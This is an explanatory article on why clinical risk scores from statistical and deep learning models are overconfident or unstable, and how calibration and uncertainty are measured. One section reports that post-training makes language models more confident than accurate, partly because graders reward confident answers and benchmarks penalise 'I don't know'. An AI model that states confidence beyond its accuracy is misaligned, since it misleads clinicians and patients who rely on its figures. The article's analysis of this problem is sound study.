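# Overconfident risk scores from clinical deep learning, and the methods for measuring their uncertainty

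## What does a clinical risk score tell you, and what does it leave out?

A clinical risk score is an estimate of the probability that a patient has a disease, or will suffer an event such as a stroke or death in hospital. A model calculates it from the patient's recorded data. Doctors use such scores to decide whom to treat, test or refer, and to tell patients what to expect. Researchers publish thousands of new models every year. Many are short statistical formulas, while others use deep learning, in which a neural network (a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable weights) learns from past cases to predict the outcome from the data. Neural networks can use raw data that short formulas can't handle. For example, one estimates the chance of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from an electrocardiogram taken while the heart was beating normally.

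Most models of either type output a single number, such as a 12% risk of dying in hospital, with no indication of how uncertain it is. This number, called a point risk prediction, can mislead in two ways. It can be more extreme than the facts justify, and it doesn't show how much it would have changed if the developers had trained the model on other patients or made slightly different choices in building it. Both problems are called overconfidence, but they need different remedies.

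### From a patient's data to a decision

The CRASH calculator is a web tool for doctors treating head injuries. It gives a patient's risk of death within 14 days and risk of an "unfavourable outcome", meaning death or severe disability, at six months. *Predicting outcome after traumatic brain injury* (MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators, 2008) describes the models behind it, which were built from the records of the 10,008 adults in the CRASH trial of corticosteroids. The basic version uses the patient's age, the score on the Glasgow coma scale (a bedside grading of consciousness), whether the pupils react to light, and whether there is a major injury elsewhere in the body. A fuller version adds findings from a CT scan. In a 2005 survey cited in the paper, 80% of doctors thought an accurate prognosis important when choosing treatments such as hyperventilation, and about as many thought so when deciding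 whether to withdraw treatment.

The calculation is a logistic regression. The model multiplies each fact by a weight estimated from the trial data and adds up the results to give a score z, which can be any number, positive or negative. A fixed S-shaped function, the sigmoid, then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts a score, z, into a risk. A z of 0 gives a risk of 0.5, a z of 0.36 gives 0.59, and a z of −3 gives about 0.05. A neural network that predicts a yes-or-no outcome uses the same final step, applying the sigmoid to the z from its last layer, known as the logit (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). The network only takes more steps to compute z. The sigmoid returns a number between 0 and 1 for any z, so an output can look like a probability without matching how often the outcome occurs.

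To act on a probability, doctors need a decision threshold, the risk at or above which they operate, prescribe or refer. Suppose an operation brings a benefit B to a patient who has cancer and does a harm H to a patient who does not. At a risk p, operating is worthwhile on average when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H. The two sides are equal at the threshold t, so t / (1 − t) = H / B.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies this to ovarian tumours, where experts often recommend advanced surgery at a 10% risk of malignancy. A 10% threshold implies that the benefit of operating on a cancer is nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation, so up to nine unnecessary operations are acceptable for each cancer. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced a range of reasonable thresholds, from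 5% (up to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer) to 40% (up to three for every two cancers). Choosing the threshold t is a medical judgement about consequences. The model supplies only the risk p, and an error in p matters most when it puts the patient on the wrong side of t.

### Ranking patients and stating their risks

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it. The standard measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every patient who had the outcome is paired with every patient who did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the outcome had the higher predicted risk. Random ranking gives an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the risks, it can be high even when the probabilities are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues point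 out that dividing every risk from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, though no woman would then reach the threshold for surgery.

A risk score is well calibrated when its predictions match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the patients given a risk of 20% have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that earlier researchers had tested on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated their risk. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

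CRASH has shown the same weakness away from home. Majdan, Lingsma and colleagues (2014), in *Performance of IMPACT, CRASH and Nijmegen models in predicting six month outcome*, checked the basic model on Austrian patients with moderate or severe injuries. Its AUC for an unfavourable outcome was a respectable 0.80, yet patients did systematically better than predicted. The average correction came to −0.505 on the scale of z. For a patient whom the model puts at 0.59, that takes z from 0.36 down to −0.14, a risk of about 0.46. (The Austrian study reached only 70% of its patients at six months, so the size of the correction is itself a little shaky.)

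Studies that report an AUC often don't report calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models for heart surgery, still lists calibration as the performance measure that machine learning studies in medicine most often omit.

### What a risk of 0.59 leaves open

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the CRASH model estimates that a hypothetical 54-year-old has a 0.59 risk of an unfavourable outcome at six months. The model therefore predicts that 59 of 100 such patients will die or be left severely disabled. Nobody can tell whether this patient will be one of the 59, and the 0.59 risk already expresses that uncertainty about the outcome.

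Unlike most such tools, CRASH also gives a 95% interval, here from 0.477 to 0.693. The interval shows the uncertainty in the count of 59 itself. If the trial had enrolled a different set of patients of the same size, the model would have had somewhat different weights and so given a different risk. Statisticians can calculate that spread from the fitted model if it is a logistic regression. For almost any model, including neural networks, they can use the bootstrap, in which they redraw the training patients at random many times, retrain the model each time, and see how much this patient's risk changes.

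For the 54-year-old, the plausible risk runs from about 48 to 69 in 100, and every value in that range is high. Riley and colleagues then imagine a wider interval, from 0.081 to 0.891. The best guess could still be 0.59, so a screen that shows only "59%" would look the same in both cases. But with the wider interval, the patient might belong to a group in which 8 in 100 do badly or to one in which 89 do, which makes it doubtful whether the model can inform any decision about this person.

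Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if one knew the true risk given the recorded data. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2026) defines it more strictly, as what remains with the best possible function and unlimited examples to learn it from. The true risk depends on which data are recorded. Adding a CT scan can change a patient's risk, and both figures can be right, because each describes the people who share the facts entered so far. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that a truly individual risk does not exist, because one person belongs to an unlimited number of groups. Sealed Envelope, the company behind the online CRASH calculator, warns on the CRASH website that the predictions rest on average outcomes and can only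 support clinical judgement.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the risk itself, and more or better data can reduce it. It comes partly from the limited number of patients in the data and partly from the developers' choices, such as the type of model and how they handle each predictor. Barreñada and colleagues also include differences in measurement and population between where developers built a model and where doctors use it. The CRASH interval reflects only the limited number of patients, so the Austrian correction could lower a risk from 0.59 to 0.46, below the interval's lower limit of 0.477.

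Dataset shift is a difference in patients or practices between a model's training and its use. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, describe two simple forms. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but patients with the same features keep the same risk. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the patients who have it look the same as before. Real cases can involve several changes at once. The Austrian patients were 49 years old on average, compared with 37 in the CRASH trial. Having no reacting pupil also multiplied the odds of an unfavourable outcome by 3.3 in the original model, but by 7.7 when Majdan and colleagues refitted it to their own data. The calculator can also be wrong for older patients. *Mortality and One-Year Functional Outcome in Elderly and Very Old Patients* (2015) followed 97 Norwegians aged 65 or over with severe head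 injuries. CRASH predicted an unfavourable outcome for all of them, and 72% had one at one year.

### Two senses of "overconfident"

In the first sense, a model is overconfident when its predicted probabilities lie too close to 0 or 1 compared with observed frequencies. Statisticians detect this with the calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of the predictions is right and below 1 when they are too extreme. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues includes a model for coronary artery disease whose slope was 0.63 among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. A slope of 0.63 means that z varies too much from patient to patient and needs multiplying by 0.63. Taken alone, that correction brings a stated risk of 95% down to about 86%, and lifts a stated 5% to about 14%. (The Innsbruck predictions were also too high overall. That is a separate error, the same one as Framingham's, and it is not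 overconfidence in this sense.)

Overconfidence is easy to overlook when the predicted risk is low. A risk of 5% is a confident prediction that the event will not happen. If 14% of patients with that score actually have the event, and the threshold for surgery is 10%, a woman with that score is falsely reassured and misses an operation that her true risk would have justified.

In the second sense, an estimate is overconfident when its users see it as firm even though equally good models would give the same patient very different numbers. Kompa and colleagues retrained a simple heart disease model on 1,000 bootstrapped datasets and compared its predictions for two patients. The patients' average risks were similar, at 55% and 65%, and neither was extreme. But the standard deviation across the retrained models was 7.6 percentage points for the patient at 55% and 15.3 for the patient at 65%,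 whom the researchers would flag as needing more information before any decision.

Miscalibration and instability can each occur without the other. A network might give a patient a score of 0.98 every time its developers retrain it, even though only 85% of such patients have the outcome. Another model's scores might match the observed frequencies at every level of risk, while its score for any one patient depends heavily on which patients were in the training data.

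### Expected calibration error

The most common single measure of miscalibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, sort the patients into groups, or bins, by predicted risk. In each bin m, take the average predicted risk pₘ and the observed frequency of the outcome oₘ. The ECE is the average gap between them, weighted by the number of patients nₘ in each bin out of N in total:

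ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |oₘ − pₘ|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Average predicted risk | Patients with the outcome | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.2 | 600 | 0.04 | 54 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 200 | 0.30 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.60 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
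| Over 0.8 | 100 | 0.90 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| **ECE** | | | | | | **0.060** |

Although the ECE is only 0.06, 54 patients in the lowest bin had the outcome, 30 more than the model predicted. The ECE also doesn't show whether the model overestimated or underestimated risk, and it depends on where the analyst draws the bins. If all 1,000 patients are put into one bin, the average predicted risk and the observed frequency are both 23.4%, so the ECE is zero. A useless model that gave every patient a risk of 23.4% would also have an ECE of zero. For such reasons, Van Calster and colleagues, in their 2024 guidance, prefer a plot of observed against predicted risk to any single summary figure.

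Papers on neural networks often use a variant of the ECE. Guo and colleagues bin predictions by the model's confidence in the class it considers most likely, then compare that confidence with how often the class is correct. A patient with a 4% predicted risk counts as a 96% confident prediction of "no event" and goes into the same bin as a patient with a 96% predicted risk, which mixes false reassurance with false alarms. Neither version of the ECE detects overconfidence in the second sense.

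### How often the uncertainty is missing

Most clinical prediction models give only a point estimate, according to Riley and colleagues. They cite IMPACT, a well-established calculator for head injuries, which shows no uncertainty interval. Some of these omissions are deliberate, because statisticians disagree about whether patients should be shown an interval at all. Machine learning models leave out more. Kompa and colleagues looked at four of the most cited medical models published since 2016 and found that none had a reported calibration or a way to withhold a prediction in a doubtful case.

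Loftus, Shickel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, searched three medical databases for deep learning studies that measured uncertainty. They searched titles and abstracts for particular words, so they will have missed some studies, but they found only 30 of adequate quality. Of these, 24 dealt with medical imaging, half of them with MRI scans. Five of the other six predicted the properties of chemical compounds. Only one used patients' clinical records, alongside other data, to forecast the course of a disease.

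## Why do neural networks give probabilities that are too extreme?

To train a neural network, a program runs past patients' data through it, compares each predicted risk p with what happened, and adjusts the network's weights to lower a penalty called the log loss. A patient who had the outcome adds −log(p) to the loss, and a patient who did not adds −log(1 − p). A prediction of 0.9 therefore adds 0.11 to the loss if the patient had the outcome and 2.30 if not.

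Real training sets contain a limited number of patients and record each patient's outcome as 0 or 1, not the underlying risk. A network with enough weights can fit these outcomes almost perfectly, and its predicted risks then move towards 0 and 1. With unlimited patients, training should produce calibrated risks, because the log loss is then lowest when every predicted risk equals the true one.

### How training drives up confidence

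Suppose a model cannot distinguish ten training patients, so it gives them all the same score z, and nine of them had the outcome. Their average loss is lowest when z is 2.2, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 0.9. If z rises to 4, a risk of 0.98, the loss falls slightly for the nine but rises from 2.3 to 4.0 for the tenth. The average rises from 0.33 to 0.42, so training brings z back down.

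A large network can distinguish the tenth patient from the other nine, perhaps by a smudge on the scan that has nothing to do with the disease. It gives that patient a negative z and now classifies all ten correctly, so making the scores more extreme lowers the loss. Moving every z from 2 to 4 (and the tenth from −2 to −4) cuts the average loss from 0.127 to 0.018, and moving them to 8 (and −8) cuts it to 0.0003. The loss never reaches zero, so further training keeps pushing the risks towards 0 and 1. About nine in ten new patients like these will still have the outcome, but the network will give most of them a risk close to 1.

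According to Guo and colleagues (2017), neural networks give probabilities that are too extreme because of how they reduce their training loss. Once a network classifies almost all its training cases correctly, it can lower its log loss further only by raising its confidence.

Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. This was surprising because a 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks.

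They then varied the design of the networks. Adding layers or making each layer wider made the ECE substantially worse. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers to make training more stable, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, improved calibration. Calibration kept improving as they increased the penalty well past the point where accuracy was best, so a developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will probably use too little for good calibration.

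In one training run, a network kept getting better at choosing the right class while its probabilities got worse. Partway through, the researchers reduced the size of the training steps, and both the error rate and the log loss on test images dropped immediately. Over the rest of the run, the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, but the test log loss rose. The version with the fewest errors was therefore overconfident. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved what causes miscalibration, but they reported that it goes with large networks and weak regularization (regularization is any technique, such as weight decay, that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely).

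### Logistic regression is overconfident too

One of the networks in the 2017 study had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that ordinary logistic regression is also overconfident, even when it is exactly the right model and there are many more patients than predictors. The size of a network is therefore not the only reason its confidence can exceed its accuracy.

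Their theorem makes four assumptions. Each patient has d predictors, which are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The true risk comes from a logistic model with some fixed set of true weights. The analyst fits the weights by minimizing the log loss, with no regularization. Finally, the number of patients n and the number of predictors d both grow without limit, while the ratio d/n settles at a small constant κ. Then, for every predicted risk p between 0.5 and 1,

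p − (observed frequency among patients given p) → C(p, κ) > 0

and, when κ is small, C(p, κ) is roughly a constant times κ. Below 0.5 the same error occurs in mirror image, with predicted risks that are too low. The excess confidence is thus of order d/n, and halving the number of patients roughly doubles it.

Suppose only age affects the risk and the other 99 predictors are pure noise. In any finite set of patients, each noise predictor will correlate slightly with the outcome by chance, so the fitted model gives it a small weight. In new patients, those weights increase the spread of z but add no information about risk. If a new patient has a very high z, it is probably partly because the noise predictors happened to raise it, so the true z is likely to be lower.

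The proof expresses this as geometry. If the true weights form an arrow in d dimensions, the fitted weights form another arrow that is too long for how well it points in the right direction. Among patients with a fitted score z, the true score averages

(length of true weights / length of fitted weights) × cos θ × z

where θ is the angle between the arrows. For small κ the factor in front of z is below 1. If it were 0.8, a stated risk of 95% would correspond to about 91%. The true scores also scatter around their average, and because the sigmoid flattens out as it nears 1, patients above the average gain less risk than patients below it lose. That pulls the observed frequency down a little more. A calibration slope below 1 is the usual sign of weights that are too large in this way.

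The size of the problem depends on the dataset. CRASH has a handful of predictors and about 10,000 patients, so its d/n is below 0.001 and this source of overconfidence hardly matters. If a hospital team fits a model to 100 laboratory values from each of 400 patients, d/n is 0.25. Bai and colleagues simulated 100 predictors at ratios of 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. The fitted model was overconfident at every ratio, and more so at higher ones. The theoretical curves almost coincided with the simulated ones. In the theorem, half of the patients have the outcome. If only 5% do, 400 patients include 20 cases, and the fitted weights are likely to be noisier than in the theorem at the same d/n.

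Classical statistics is more reassuring because it assumes that d stays fixed while n grows, in which case the model is about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident. Regularization also helps if it shrinks the fitted weights without turning them too far from the right direction. Overconfidence is not mathematically inevitable, since Bai and colleagues got underconfidence by replacing the sigmoid with a specially built curve, though only for predicted risks between 0.50 and 0.51. When there are more predictors than patients, a model can separate the training patients perfectly. No finite set of weights is then the best one, and the scores become more and more extreme, as they did for the ten patients above.

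### Confidence far from the training data

Training also doesn't constrain a network's output for patients unlike those in the training data. Many networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such a network's confidence approaches 100% as inputs move farther from the training data in almost any direction.

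A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. If we multiply all of a patient's values by a larger and larger number, the input eventually stays in one region, where the scores change at a constant rate without limit. The sigmoid, or the softmax when there are several classes, then pushes the probability of one class toward 1. The proof assumes only that no two classes have linear functions with identical slopes in the same region, which would be very unusual in a normally trained network.

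Suppose z rises by 0.5 for each standard deviation by which a blood result exceeds the average. At three standard deviations, z is 1.5 and the risk is 82%. At ten, perhaps because someone entered the result in the wrong unit, z is 5 and the risk is 99.3%, although no training patient had a value anywhere near it. Logistic regression does the same, because it uses a single straight-line formula for z. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides every z by a fixed number, can't remove the effect, because z still grows without limit.

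Some models become less confident as inputs get further from the training data. A radial basis function network adds up contributions from its training examples, and each contribution shrinks with distance, so the network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when an input is far from the data. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow indefinitely. Pixel values have a fixed range, so it doesn't apply directly to scans. It is more of a concern for laboratory results and other measurements that developers have not capped.

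### Sharpness of the loss surface

More recent work follows calibration during training instead of measuring it only at the end. The log loss is called sharp at a given setting of the weights if a small change in the weights would change the loss a lot. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on photographs with five training algorithms, recording its ECE and sharpness as the weights changed. On the training images the two rose and fell together, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.92.

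They trace the link to the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes. An average of e^(−margin), in which small and negative margins count most, sets an upper limit on both the ECE and the sharpness. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, both must shrink towards zero as the margins grow.

However, an ECE near zero on the training data does not show that a network will be well calibrated on new images. The network is almost 100% confident about the training images and also 100% correct, so its confidence matches its accuracy. On new images it remains as confident but is less accurate. The clearest case was Muon, a recent training algorithm that produced unusually large margins. With Muon, the training ECE fell almost to zero, but the network was severely overconfident on test images. On test data the correlation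 between ECE and sharpness was at least 0.96 for three of the algorithms, but only 0.15 for the widely used AdamW and −0.10 for Muon.

Sharpness therefore seems more to accompany overconfidence than to cause it. SAM, an algorithm designed to find flat regions, kept sharpness low, but its calibration during training was about as poor as that of the standard methods. In a second experiment with a larger network, however, SAM had the best test ECE of four algorithms, at 0.020 against 0.061 to 0.081 for the rest. Morosini and colleagues also added penalties to the loss to keep margins large when an image changes slightly. These penalties cut Muon's test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019 without reducing accuracy. All of these experiments used small photographs, not medical data.

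In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) improved calibration more simply by making a network's last layer learn more slowly than the rest. This fits the account above, since the last layer sets the size of the scores, although they arrived at the method differently.

### Newer image networks

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that overconfidence had not grown steadily since 2017 as networks became larger and more accurate. Several recent families were both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, the standard collection of everyday photographs. These included Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words.

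Within most families, the larger models had a slightly higher calibration error after the researchers corrected for average over- or underconfidence. But the differences between families were bigger, and neither model size nor the amount of preliminary training explained them. One network had a corrected ECE of 0.0185 after preliminary training on either 1.3 million or 300 million images. Longer training made models more accurate but worse calibrated, much as in 2017. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture mattered most, because the best-calibrated families did not use convolution, which slides small filters across an image.

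That does not hold for medical images. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, first tested a still newer generation of networks on ImageNet and found that they were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of only 0.038. The researchers then retrained four architectures on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and scans of the retina. On all four tasks the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers, so a ranking from everyday photographs is a poor guide to which network to trust in a clinic.

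The newest networks may be underconfident because of their training recipes, though Hekler and colleagues did not separate the possible causes. Some of those recipes discourage scores close to 0 or 1. Label smoothing trains the network towards a target such as 0.95 instead of 1, so a score above 0.95 raises the loss. Mixup blends two images and their labels, which has a similar effect.

Two medical networks show how much the training method matters. *DUET-Net*, which classifies brain tumours on MRI scans, was mildly overconfident. Its ECE was 0.041 to 0.072 on three datasets before any correction, and its developers had to divide its scores by 1.28 to 1.48 to calibrate them. In a two-class problem, dividing by 1.48 turns a stated 95% into 88%. By contrast, *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata* describes a classifier of bone lesions on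 X-rays whose developers combined label smoothing, Mixup and several similar techniques. In the examples shown, its confidence in malignant lesions that it classified correctly was only 64% to 71%. The model's agreement with the true diagnoses (a kappa of 0.932) implies that it was right about 95% of the time, so its probabilities were probably too cautious. This is also miscalibration, although the developers present the low confidence as a safety feature.

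### Models that combine images and text

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text, such as X-rays with their reports, and can classify a new image by comparing it with written descriptions. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,638 experiments on eight such models, four general and four medical, using retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope slides of tissue. They adapted each model to its task with a few labelled examples.

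Whether the models were overconfident or underconfident depended on the type of image. On retinal photographs, the closely examined models were underconfident because the correct class scored barely higher than the others. On tissue slides, overconfidence was more prominent. The effects of a training penalty that widens the margins between classes matched this pattern.

| Model and images | Accuracy | ECE, standard training | ECE, wider margins |
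|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedCLIP, retina | 67.5% | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| MedCLIP, retina | 59.8% | 0.067 | 0.049 |
| BioMedCLIP, chest X-ray | 73.6% | 0.078 | 0.057 |
| MedCLIP, chest X-ray | 65.8% | 0.240 | 0.200 |
| PLIP, tissue slides | 85.4% | 0.070 | 0.099 |
| QuiltNet, tissue slides | 86.7% | 0.062 | 0.086 |

Medical models were generally better calibrated than general ones, but training on medical data does not guarantee good calibration. MedCLIP had an ECE of 0.240 on chest X-rays, while BioMedCLIP, which learned from a much broader collection of medical images and text, was far better calibrated on the same task. Calibration also depends partly on chance. When Sharifdeen and colleagues changed only the random start of training, MedCLIP's ECE on retinal images varied with a standard deviation of 0.025, which is large compared with the average of 0.067.

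### Language models

Large language models go through two stages of training. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, again by lowering a log loss. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, usually by training it to imitate good answers (instruction tuning) and then rewarding it for answers that people prefer. Most of the miscalibration comes from post-training.

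Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects to compare six models before and after post-training. They checked the probability each model gave to each of the four possible answers against how often answers given that probability were correct.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant |
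|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Post-training and the chat format, in which the model replies to a user's message, together made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose by an average of 0.158, of which 0.131 came from post-training and the rest from the chat format. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage did not solve the problem. The ECE of the larger Llama model's stated percentages was 0.17 before post-training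 and 0.41 after it.

The likely reason is that post-training no longer rewards accurate probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the automatic graders used at this stage tend to favour confident answers, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most tests of language models score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which gives developers seeking high scores an incentive to train models that guess. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), on medical models that handle both images and text, also attributes the loss of calibration to post-training, and notes that instruction tuning raises confidence faster than accuracy.

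These multiple-choice questions test general knowledge and have right answers that a model could know, but nobody can know whether a particular patient will die within 30 days. One way to estimate that risk is to train a language model further on patients' notes, as *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did with three medical language models and notes from MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital records. *CURA* then added training penalties that discourage confident mistakes and pull each patient's predicted risk towards the rate among similar patients. For death within 30 days, one model's log loss fell from 0.231 to 0.146 and its AUC rose from 0.881 to 0.890.

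A fall that large suggests the original risks were badly off, but they may not have been too extreme. Wang and colleagues trained their models with a loss that weights the two outcomes differently, a common way to keep rare events from having too little influence on training. If each death counts ten times as much as each survival, the loss is lowest when a patient with a true risk of 5% gets a predicted risk of about 34%. That error raises everyone's predicted risk, as happened with NICE Framingham, and part of the improvement may come from undoing it.

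The amount of extra training also matters. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), which examines the same kind of further training in general language models, reports that the quality of a model's confidence scores can change sharply from one pass through the training data to the next, and with the number of training examples. A developer who checks calibration and then trains a little longer can't assume the result still holds.

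The other way is to describe the patient and ask the model for a number. *TRIAGE* (2026) tried this on MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the same database, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Seven values made up 75.3% of the risks from gpt-oss-120b and 86.5% of those from Qwen3-14B. This clustering is a separate fault from overconfidence, because each value could in principle match the observed frequency among the patients who received it. But a model that uses so few values may well give the same figure to patients whose true risks are 8% and 12%, and with a decision threshold of 10% those two patients need different treatment.

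## Can a well-calibrated model still be unreliable for one patient?

A model that gives a risk of 10% to patients whose true risks are 8% and 12% can be perfectly calibrated. If there are as many patients at 8% as at 12%, 10% of them will have the outcome, just as the model predicted. Calibration compares predictions with outcomes in a group, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Nobody can check a single patient's risk this way, because the patient either has the outcome or doesn't.

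Two models can also be equally well calibrated and still sort the same patients differently. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) gives an example with six patients, three of whom have the outcome. A model puts three patients in a high-risk group, where two have the outcome, and three in a low-risk group, where one does. There are nine ways to divide the patients like this. All nine give the same calibration and AUC, but no patient is in the same group in all nine.

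### 200 networks that differed only in their random seed

A neural network's weights usually start as random numbers, and the network usually trains on patients in random order. A number called the random seed sets both. In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020) tested how much the seed matters when predicting death in hospital from the intensive-care records in MIMIC-III. They used recurrent networks, which read a record in sequence, here in one-day blocks of drugs, laboratory results and clinical notes. After tuning the design, they trained 200 copies that differed only in the seed.

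The 200 networks performed almost equally well on the test patients, with a mean AUC of 0.862 (standard deviation 0.003) and a mean ECE of 0.016 (standard deviation 0.004). A developer choosing by such measures could have ended up with any of them. But for some patients, the networks' predicted risks differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. That is the worst case, and a few outliers among 200 networks can stretch the range, so typical disagreement was smaller. Predicted risks varied less on average for patients who survived than for those who died. A patient's average risk didn't determine the spread, so a doctor couldn't have guessed the spread from the score.

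To see whether the spread affected decisions, Dusenberry and colleagues gave each network its own threshold, chosen so that the network flagged 70% of the patients who died (a recall of 70%). They show the results for two patients. The networks agreed about one and were sharply divided about the other. Because each network had its own threshold, a network whose risks were all somewhat high would not have flagged more patients for that reason. The networks disagreed about which patients were at highest risk. (The study also tried Bayesian networks as a cheaper way to measure the same spread.)

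A well-calibrated model can be unstable only up to a point, because random errors make the highest scores too high, just as noise predictors do in logistic regression. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, found in simulations and case studies that instability eventually shows up as miscalibration in new patients. A model with an ECE of 0.016 could therefore still have large swings in its scores for a minority of patients, but probably not for most patients.

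### Five ways to diagnose a blood clot

Changing the algorithm can also change a patient's predicted risk. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) built five models from the records of 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Ultrasound had confirmed a clot in 1,146 of them (19%). Every model used the same six inputs: age, sex, the result of a D-dimer blood test, any previous thrombosis, active cancer, and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely.

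Two of the models were logistic regressions, one with a "ridge" penalty that shrinks the weights, much as weight decay does. The random forest combined the predictions of 1,000 decision trees by vote. The support vector machine was fitted to find the widest gap between patients with and without a clot, and another model converted its output to probabilities. The neural network had only one hidden layer, so the study tests the choice of algorithm, not deep learning as such.

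The table shows how the models performed at a threshold of 2%, which is low because a missed clot can be fatal. It also gives the risks for patient 195.

| Model | AUC | Calibration | Patient 195 | Patients with a clot at or above 2% | Patients without a clot below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | Good | 1.1% | 98% | 31% |
| Ridge regression | 0.84 | High risks slightly too low | 2.8% | 100% | 0% |
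| Neural network | 0.84 | Good | 1.2% | 82% | 75% |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | Too low in places | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.81 | Too high in places | 0% | 81% | 81% |

Two models put patient 195's risk above the threshold and three put it below. Most of that disagreement comes from miscalibration. The random forest and the support vector machine, which were clearly miscalibrated, gave the most extreme risks, 0% and 10%. The 2.8% from ridge regression has little to do with this patient in particular, because that model's penalty pulls every risk towards the average of 19%, and it put nobody below 2%. The two well-calibrated models nearly agreed, at 1.1% and 1.2%. For another patient they gave 36% and 37%, while the random forest gave 3%.

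Even so, the two well-calibrated models would have led to different decisions for many patients. The neural network cleared far more patients without a clot, but it also missed about 206 of the 1,146 clots, against about 23 for logistic regression. Yusufujiang and colleagues attribute this to differences in risk, some of them small, among patients near the threshold. But about 5% of the patients to whom the network gave a risk below 2% had a clot, so it was poorly calibrated where the decision was made, even though its calibration looked good over the whole range. Models that are also calibrated around the threshold would probably disagree less than these figures suggest. The researchers also tested each model on the patients they had used to build it, which can make a flexible model look better than it is.

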